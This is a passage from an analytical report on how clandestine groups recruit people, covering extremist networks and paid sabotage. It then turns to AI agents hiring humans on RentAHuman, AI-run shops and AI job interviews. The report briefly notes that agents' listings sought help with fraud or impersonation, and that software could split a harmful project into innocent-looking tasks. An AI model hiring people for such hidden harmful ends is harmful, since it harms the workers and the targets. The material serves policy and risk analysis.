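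Networks of this kind are common elsewhere, though often less complete. Jensen, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Choosing Where to Fight*, cite research in which 81% of Australian Islamic State fighters and 46% of Canadian ones had a link to at least one other fighter. Part of the variation may come from how the cases were discovered. Police who identify one member of a network will investigate that person's friends, while someone who left alone may never appear in the data.

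All these studies look only at people who went, so they have the same weakness as the finding that most Presbyterians knew a member before joining a congregation. Jensen and colleagues partly solve the problem by comparing two groups of American Islamic State supporters who chose different costly actions. Of the 224 people, 135 had tried to travel to the war and 89 had plotted an attack in the United States.

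| | Tried to travel | Plotted at home |
|---|---|---|
| Had an extremist relative, partner or old friend | 48% | 13% |
| Average number of ties to other American extremists | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Knew someone experienced in helping fighters travel | 30% | None |
| Had an informant or undercover officer among their contacts | Just over 40% | Nearly 60% |

The odds of having tried to travel were 5.6 times as high for people with a trusted tie as for people without one, after allowing for age, sex, immigrant background, police infiltration and the decline of Islamic State. Jensen and colleagues think most of the plotters would have preferred to travel but knew nobody who could help. Munir Abdulkader, for example, had saved for a plane ticket but had no known extremist contacts in the United States, and he worried about travelling without established contacts in Islamic State territory. After an informant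 asked whether he had thought about "other jobs", he began planning a shooting in Ohio.

His case supports the explanation, but Jensen and colleagues couldn't establish what most of the others had originally wanted. Someone who prefers to attack alone has less reason to make extremist friends, so that preference could also explain the lack of ties. The study can't show how many people with extremist relatives did nothing illegal.

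The last row of the table shows that recruits have good reason to fear that a stranger online is a police officer. About half of the 224 people had an informant or undercover officer among their contacts. Of those with trusted ties, 16% had contact with an undercover officer, compared with 26% of those without. Some plots might not have existed without the police, and these almost always count as failures. That makes people who rely on strangers look less capable than they would have been on their own, though undercover police are a real hazard of recruiting through strangers.

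### People paid for sabotage and spying

Paying strangers for small jobs largely avoids the recruiter's dilemma, since someone who knows almost nothing has little to betray. Russia has used hired strangers against Ukraine and its European supporters, and Iran has used them in Israel.

The best data on individuals come from *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) by ICCT, a research centre on terrorism in The Hague. It covers incidents in Europe that the researchers could confidently attribute to Russia. The Ukrainian figures come from the country's security service, as reported in Babel's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation* and by the news site NikVesti. For Israel, IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* gives the number charged, and Crissy's *Spies among us* gives the ages of suspects in 35 earlier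 cases.

| | Europe | Ukraine | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for | Russia | Russia | Iran |
| People | 172 identified | More than 700 detained | At least 60 charged |
| Period | February 2022 to February 2026 | From spring 2024 to about mid-2025 | From October 2023 to 2026 |
| Ages | 11 under 18 (6%), largest group mostly in their thirties to fifties | 175 under 18 (25%) | 13 to 72 |

These totals aren't directly comparable, because a person can be identified or detained without being charged, and charged without being convicted. Ukraine's security service is also fighting a war and has reasons to publicise its arrests.

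Teenagers are a minority everywhere, though they get much of the press coverage. IMI's *SBU*, which reports another statement by the Ukrainian service, puts the share of minors at 22%. It adds that 55% of those exposed were unemployed and 7% had earlier convictions. In Europe, by contrast, ICCT found that 26% had a criminal record.

Most of the pay was low. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* reports that recruits in nearly all the Israeli cases got a few hundred dollars at most, although IBTimes UK mentions a 14-year-old who received about $1,170. About half of the people in the ICCT data travelled to another country for the job, and most of these travellers got only a few hundred euros. A January 2026 report by RUSI, a British defence institute, gives a range from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for more serious crimes. It also found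 that several saboteurs were never paid, according to Charter97 (2026).

### How far money replaces conviction and trust

According to ICCT, money was the most important motive, and all but one of the people who sympathised with Russia were also motivated by payment. About 95% had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) concludes that "money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents." Sponsors evidently don't need recruits who believe in the cause to carry out an arson attack or take a photograph.

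Sympathisers may still be useful for harder jobs, even to a sponsor who can hire people with no interest in the cause. ICCT identified 26 people (15%) with clear pro-Kremlin views. They often received several thousand euros, probably because they would attempt more ambitious attacks. One group burned down a London warehouse that held equipment for Ukraine.

Personal ties still matter. About 90% of the people in the ICCT data acted with at least one other person, often in a larger group, and friends played a crucial part in recruiting the youngest. Some Ukrainian refugees took jobs for people they had known before the war. An online recruiter who hires one person may therefore also get that person's friends, who already trust one another even if they have no reason to trust the client.

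Many of the saboteurs are also used more than once, despite their reputation as disposable. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) found that more than a third of 145 agents had taken part in several operations, and more than a quarter had worked in several countries.

Court records overstate how often recruits take more than one job, because each extra job is another chance to be caught. If 80% of recruits did one job and 20% did three, and each job carried a 20% chance of exposing the recruit, about 49% of the repeat offenders would enter the records, compared with 20% of the others. Repeat offenders would then make up 38% of the people in the records, almost twice their 20% share of recruits.

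### Reliability and exposure

None of these counts shows what share of paid jobs succeed. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. It also reports that cheap recruitment has reduced competence and secrecy. In UNN's *Sabotage and terrorist attacks*, a security service spokesman said that many people in Ukraine were arrested while still preparing. Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, counted 120 thwarted Iranian espionage incidents in 2025, and all the assassination plots that Crissy describes failed.

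Security services may count a vague plan as a prevented attack, and they have an interest in reporting successes. Their counts also leave out undetected spying. The failed assassinations are easier to interpret, because a successful one would be public. These failures suggest that paying someone a few hundred dollars is much more likely to get a building photographed than a person killed.

A low success rate may not bother the sponsor much. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote the RUSI report, says in The Times' *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks help Russia by creating fear and using up security resources. A sponsor also loses much less when its hired arsonist is arrested than a jihadist group does when it loses a trained member in a failed attack.

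The sponsor still risks exposure. Schuurman found hierarchical networks in which handlers and intermediaries separate Russian officers from the people they hire. But the officers' security was inconsistent, and the full article, *Russia's low-level agents*, concludes that this limits Russia's ability to claim ignorance. Hiring more people also gives the police more phones to examine.

The campaigns have grown despite the arrests. Russia-linked arson and serious sabotage in Europe rose from 12 acts in 2023 to 34 in 2024, according to Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*. The trend in Ukraine is less clear. The spokesman quoted by UNN said such crimes were becoming less frequent, but Euromaidan Press's *From "easy money" to murder* (2026) reports that police have seen a sharp rise since 2024. The two statements were made at different times, so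 both may have been right.

### The missing denominator

All these records begin with someone who was caught or whose attack became known. They can show what happened to people late in the funnel, but not the overall rate, because nobody knows how many people the recruiters contacted. The number who appear in the records is

people in the records = people contacted × share who agree × share who are caught

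Many combinations of figures would produce the 700 people detained in Ukraine. Each row of this table shows one, with invented figures in the first three columns.

| People contacted | Share who agree | Share of those who are caught | People in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 20% | 50% | 700 |
| 140,000 | 1% | 50% | 700 |
| 700,000 | 1% | 10% | 700 |
| 7,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 700 |

The 700 detentions fit the first and last rows equally well. In the first row, one stranger in five would commit a serious crime for money, so a recruiter would hardly need an AI system to find enough people. In the last row, only one in a thousand agrees, so the campaign depends on contacting huge numbers of people, and cheap AI conversation would help a great deal.

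A few figures give a rough idea of how many people were contacted. Babel reports that by the end of May 2025, about 50 Ukrainian minors had told the police about attempts to recruit them. That is less than a third of the 175 minors detained, so most approaches to minors must go unreported. In Israel, a speaker quoted in The Times of Israel's *Ashkelon man indicted for allegedly spying for Iran* claimed that a double-digit number of pupils at a single well-regarded high school had admitted to online contact with Iranians. A school that came to public attention is unlikely to be typical, and contact may mean only answering a message. If the school were even roughly typical, though, the 60 or so people charged would be a tiny fraction of those contacted.

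Israel also offers a rough test of what happens when recruiters make more attempts. Shin Bet reported that recruitment attempts rose by 400% in 2025, to five times the 2024 number, and counted 25 indictments that year. Saltzman, in a Times of Israel blog post, puts the number of people charged by the middle of 2025 at around 40, so at least 15 or so must have been charged before 2025. Indictments therefore seem to have risen by no more than about two thirds, far less than attempts did.

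One would expect this if the most willing people had responded first, or if publicity about the arrests had made others more careful. It could also be an artefact, because charges come months after the first contact, the two counts come from different sources, and Shin Bet can count only the attempts it hears about.

The share who are caught is just as uncertain. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified who was responsible. ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany over four years to Russia. Even if all 15 had happened in 2025, they would be less than 5% of that year's suspected attempts. The remainder presumably includes undetected Russian operations, acts by other people and incidents that weren't sabotage.

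The records also undercount incidents from recent years, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. ICCT added 41 incidents to its list in its February 2026 update, and 29 of them had happened before the second half of 2025, mostly in 2024. Anyone who used the latest figures to judge whether AI had increased recruitment would therefore count too few incidents in the most relevant months.

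Better court records still wouldn't show how many people recruiters contacted, because people who ignore a recruiter's message have committed no crime and seldom report it. The recruiters' own logs would contain this number, but recruiters are unlikely to publish them. Legal marketplaces where AI systems hire people for errands could record every offer, refusal and completed job.

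## AI systems that recruit and hire people

The best-known marketplace of this kind is RentAHuman, which Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened on 1 February 2026. Its intended customers are AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can write software or answer e-mail, but it needs a person to collect a parcel or look inside a shop.

### How an agent hires someone

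*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how AI agents hire people through the site RentAHuman. A developer connects an agent to the site. The agent searches people's profiles by location and hourly rate, then either messages one of them or posts a task and waits for applications. The site holds the agent's money in escrow during the job. The worker sends evidence, usually a photo with a time or location stamp, and the agent releases the payment once it accepts the evidence.

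The tasks are mostly small. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions checking that a shop's address exists, holding up a sign, filming an ordinary hour of one's day, and finding a dry tree to water.

Workers on such a site have already offered their services, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone. Becher reports that 130 people had signed up by the first morning and 1,000 by the next day, and that another 145,000 joined the day after.

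### More than a hundred applications for each filled place

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. One listing can offer many places, and some offered 500 for people to follow a social media account. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10.

| | Number |
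|---|---|
| Views of the listings | 568,948 |
| Applications | 50,953 |
| Places on offer | 12,049 |
| Places filled | 295 |

The last figure needs correcting. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, but by their own count only 85 listings were assigned, partly filled or completed. The 295 must be the number of places filled, which is 2.4% of the places on offer. One of their tables gives lower figures, with 29,953 applications and 0.8% of places filled. Whichever figures are right, it took at least 100 applications on average to fill one place.

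A lack of requesters who would choose someone and pay therefore held the marketplace back. It had enough applicants, so an agent that was better at persuading people to apply would only have added more. An AI system could easily read 50,000 applications, but the agents on the site seem to have made little use of this ability. In the same table, places posted through the site's software interfaces were filled only about a third as often as those posted through the web page, although people who saw the two kinds of listing were almost equally likely to apply.

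By March, RentAHuman had about 590,000 workers and 11,300 tasks, according to Becher. The task count probably measures places rather than listings, since the site's February total exactly matched the number of places in Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings. Tani said that workers had completed about 5,500 jobs, fewer than one for every 100 people registered. That is far more than would be expected from the February listings, perhaps because agents can also book people directly, without a public listing.

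Many workers earned nothing. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how a reporter spent two days offering to work and made no money.

Some workers were paying the site. Liteplo's profile in *RentAHuman*, a page published by the company's investor Y Combinator, lists recurring revenue of $20,000 a month after two weeks. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, and Becher mentions only one, a $9.99 monthly fee for a verified account, which those who hire don't pay. If that fee was the source, about 2,000 people were paying to look more trustworthy when the public listings had filled 295 places.

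### Completed jobs with no worker

Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 listings as completed, but 35 of these had no worker recorded. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many requesters get what they want while people are still applying, then close the listing without accepting or paying anyone. One of them tested this by applying for a job to follow an Instagram page, following it, and sending a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

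One unpaid test can't show how common this is. Some requesters may have closed a listing because they no longer needed the work, or hired someone through a private message and paid outside the site. At least 18 listings directed people to outside channels for contact or payment. A "completed" label on this marketplace therefore isn't reliable evidence that a person did the job and was paid.

Escrow protects workers only after a requester has accepted them for a job. This is enough for a parcel delivery, because applicants have nothing to hand over before they get the job, but not for tasks so small that applicants complete them as part of applying.

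### Who or what posts the tasks

Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) arrived through programmatic channels, meaning interfaces built for software instead of the ordinary web page. People can also use these channels without an autonomous AI, for example by writing a short script that posts 20 tasks at once, or by asking a chatbot to draft a listing, correcting the wording and telling it to post. The 32.7% is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of tasks that AI agents created.

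Mehta and Deshkumar found good evidence of automation. Among programmatic posts, 41.8% of the gaps between consecutive listings were under a minute, compared with 16.7% for posts made on the web page. The busiest programmatic account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and used three names, one of them "Claude". Many titles were nearly identical. Even if software did the posting, a person may still have decided what to ask for.

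An AI agent that controls a web browser can also be mistaken for a human customer. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 32.7% as the minimum share of listings that were posted automatically, though the share posted by autonomous AI could be much lower. The site's labels did not help, since 300 of the 303 listings labeled the requester as human, including all 99 programmatic ones.

A few listings do look like the work of an agent. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a program for writing code. Another account offered $90 to design a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and received 31 applications, though a person could have written that listing as a joke. Becher also reports a complaint that founders of AI companies were micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own businesses.

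If most of the tasks come from people, demand on the site depends on how many errands people think of and want to pay for. An agent that hired people for its own reasons could create far more work, but it would still be spending somebody's money.

### Proving that the work happened

An AI agent can't see for itself whether someone is holding up its sign. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examines what proof requesters ask for instead. The study collected listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and 779 of them advertised a task for a worker. Two coders read each listing, and a third settled disagreements.

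| What the listing required | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of the worker's own account on another service | 24.4% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

Requesters had already cancelled 404 of these listings, so the table describes what they asked for, not what workers sent. Some of the requirements may be part of the job rather than a way to check that the worker did it. For example, a company that wants pictures of shop shelves would ask for photos even if it trusted the worker.

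A photo is good evidence only if faking it takes more trouble than doing the job. A convincing fake used to require a skilled retoucher, but an image generator can now produce a plausible shop front in seconds, while visiting the real one might take an hour. The sender may also be able to change a photo's location stamp. A verified account is not much better unless the check behind it is strict, because dishonest workers can pay the $9.99 fee too.

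Hiring two people separately is a simple alternative. If one report in ten is false and each worker decides independently whether to cheat, both reports will be false about one time in 100. At the median February price, this raises the cost from $25 to $50. It works well for facts that anyone can check, such as a shop's opening hours, but fails if one person controls both profiles, which may be one reason requesters ask workers to identify themselves. It can't confirm that a worker had a sincere conversation with a neighbour, since the second worker can't observe it.

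The requirements also create risks for workers, who may have to reveal their identity to a requester whose own identity nobody has verified. In the recruiter's dilemma described earlier, both sides need proof of trustworthiness, but here the worker supplies most of it.

YeckehZaare also compared 72 listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot with 676 labelled as human. Physical action appeared in 75.0% of the agent or bot listings and 44.7% of the human ones. This would fit with agents doing their own online work and hiring people only for the rest. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, the labels were unverified, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the apparent pattern as a hypothesis for a later study.

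Mehta and Deshkumar found in February that 91.7% of listings allowed remote work. The two studies measured different things, so this doesn't necessarily mean physical tasks became more common by May. Filming your own kitchen, for example, is a physical task that you can do from any country.

### The marketplace by December 2026

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers in February and 776,000 in July, according to Mehta and Deshkumar and to JURIST. In early December its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, listed more than 787,000 profiles, so nearly all of the growth since February had happened by July. Leaving a profile online is free, so many of these people may have stopped looking for work there.

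The homepage doesn't show how many tasks have been completed, which would be a much better measure of how the market is doing. Interest among workers seems to have fallen. In February the median listing had 29 applications, but in YeckehZaare's May collection only 52% of task listings showed any. The two collections found their listings in different ways, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The company's Y Combinator page still listed only three people. It mentioned recording household chores to train robots, taking photos in shops, finding people for a video shoot, organising a local event and working with an AI-managed laundromat. The December homepage also advertised sign campaigns, user tests and design comparisons. A human marketing manager might buy these services, so agents' own demand for labour may not have been enough to support the business.

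Competitors did worse. When YeckehZaare checked two rival marketplaces again in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

### Payment and legal responsibility

An agent can choose a worker in seconds, but the money must come from a person's or company's account. Becher lists cryptocurrency, Stripe and platform credits as ways to pay. An Iranian lawyer writing in JURIST found ordinary card and bank transfers on the payment page in July. When the lawyer registered from Iran, the site displayed a message that its tasks were not available there. An agent that can talk to people in every country may therefore be unable to pay many of them.

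A second constraint is that an AI agent can't legally be a party to a contract. JURIST suggests that the worker's counterpart might be the developer, the account owner or the platform, and that the law has yet to settle which. This matters little for a $10 photo, but someone asked to do a month's work would want to know who is legally responsible for paying them.

Whether these workers are employees is also unsettled. JURIST argues that the more exactly software specifies a job, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. Courts have disagreed about Uber drivers. Britain's Supreme Court held in 2021 that they were entitled to the minimum wage, partly because the company controlled them so tightly, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in 2026. If courts treated agents' workers as employees, hiring thousands of them for errands would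 cost much more.

Responsibility is hardest to establish when a task is part of something harmful. Mehta and Deshkumar's coders judged that dozens of the listings sought help with fraud, impersonation or other abuse. JURIST warns that software could divide a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent, much as the sponsors of paid sabotage hide the larger plan from recruits. Simple screening rules caught the abusive listings with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once posters learned to avoid suspicious wording.

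### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Fortune (2026). The start-up then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to open a shop in the city and make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

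The AI agent Luna posted job listings, held phone interviews and decided whom to hire, according to Andon Labs' launch announcement, quoted by blooloop. Luna hired two people. One of them, Felix Johnson, had been wary because of AI scams, Moneywise reports. A second agent, Mona, did the same for a café in Stockholm, advertising on Indeed and LinkedIn and interviewing baristas by phone, according to Euronews (2026).

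These agents took people from an advertisement to regular work in a physical place, which is further than most jobs on RentAHuman go. They used ordinary recruitment sites and had the backing of a real company, Andon Labs. It signed the San Francisco lease, approves significant purchases, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Johnson could therefore check that the job was genuine and knew who owed him wages. An agent without such a backer would have had to overcome the same suspicion with much less evidence that the job was genuine.

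Hiring two people is also a small test of recruitment. Managing the workers took longer and went less well than hiring them. One arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. In August 2026 Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

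The headline of Stan's article is a little misleading, because the agent needed prompting to fire anyone. The episode suggests that an agent can handle an interview competently and still fail to enforce its own rules over several months. Groups that need people to act repeatedly would have the same problem, though newer models may keep better track.

Neither business had made a profit in the periods these reports cover, so their AI managers could keep employing people only while somebody covered the losses. Thirteen days after the shop opened, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on its website, reported rising revenue, agreements with local artists and a new book club. By September a visitor found no customers, according to the summary in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The Stockholm café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less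 than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

### A gathering in a park

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives several AI agents their own computers and a shared goal, and lets the public watch. In spring 2025 the goal was to raise money for charity. The agents set up a fundraising page and a social media account, and raised about $2,000 in roughly a month, mostly for Helen Keller International. That is less than $70 a day, compared with only about $92 a day for the Save Darfur Cause, which had more than a million members.

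The agents next had to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. In June, 23 people came to the event in Dolores Park, San Francisco. This is one of the few cases in which AI systems got strangers to attend a physical gathering without paying them.

People helped in both projects. Viewers could give the agents advice in a public chat, and a human volunteer hosted the gathering, which none of the agents could attend. Many of the donors and guests presumably took part because AI agents asked them to, which was a novelty then. If such events became common, they would have to attract people some other way. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the attendance is little evidence of how well a current system could plan an event, though even a better planner would still need a human host.

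### Interviewing 70,000 applicants

When far more people apply than an employer can interview, vetting becomes the bottleneck. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested whether AI could ease it in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment with a company that recruits customer-service workers in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, based on the interview and a test score.

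| Outcome, among all applicants | AI interview compared with human interview |
|---|---|
| Received a job offer | +12% |
| Started the job | +18% |
| Still employed after 30 days | +17% |

These are relative increases, so a 12% rise takes an offer rate of 8.7% to about 9.7%. Most of the gain came at the offer stage. Dividing one row by another shows that the share of offers that led to a job start rose by only about 5%. The share of starters who stayed for a month hardly changed, which suggests that the recruiters had not simply lowered their standards.

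Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, although professional recruiters had expected them to produce worse results. Applicants did not seem to mind the AI, since 78% of those given a choice picked it.

The company presumably had vacancies for the extra recruits. RentAHuman had more workers than jobs, so better interviews would have filled few additional positions there.

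The interviews also test phone skills, which are much easier to observe than loyalty. A recruiter can hear whether an applicant speaks clearly and answers the question, and someone who does this well on the phone will probably do well in a call centre. Good answers would not show a clandestine group that an applicant is loyal, because an undercover police officer could give them too.

Even for ordinary jobs, people made the final judgement in the experiment. If reviewing an interview takes ten minutes, 70,000 interviews require nearly 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one recruiter. An employer could also have an AI system review the interviews, but Jabarian and Henkel did not test how that would affect the quality of the hires.
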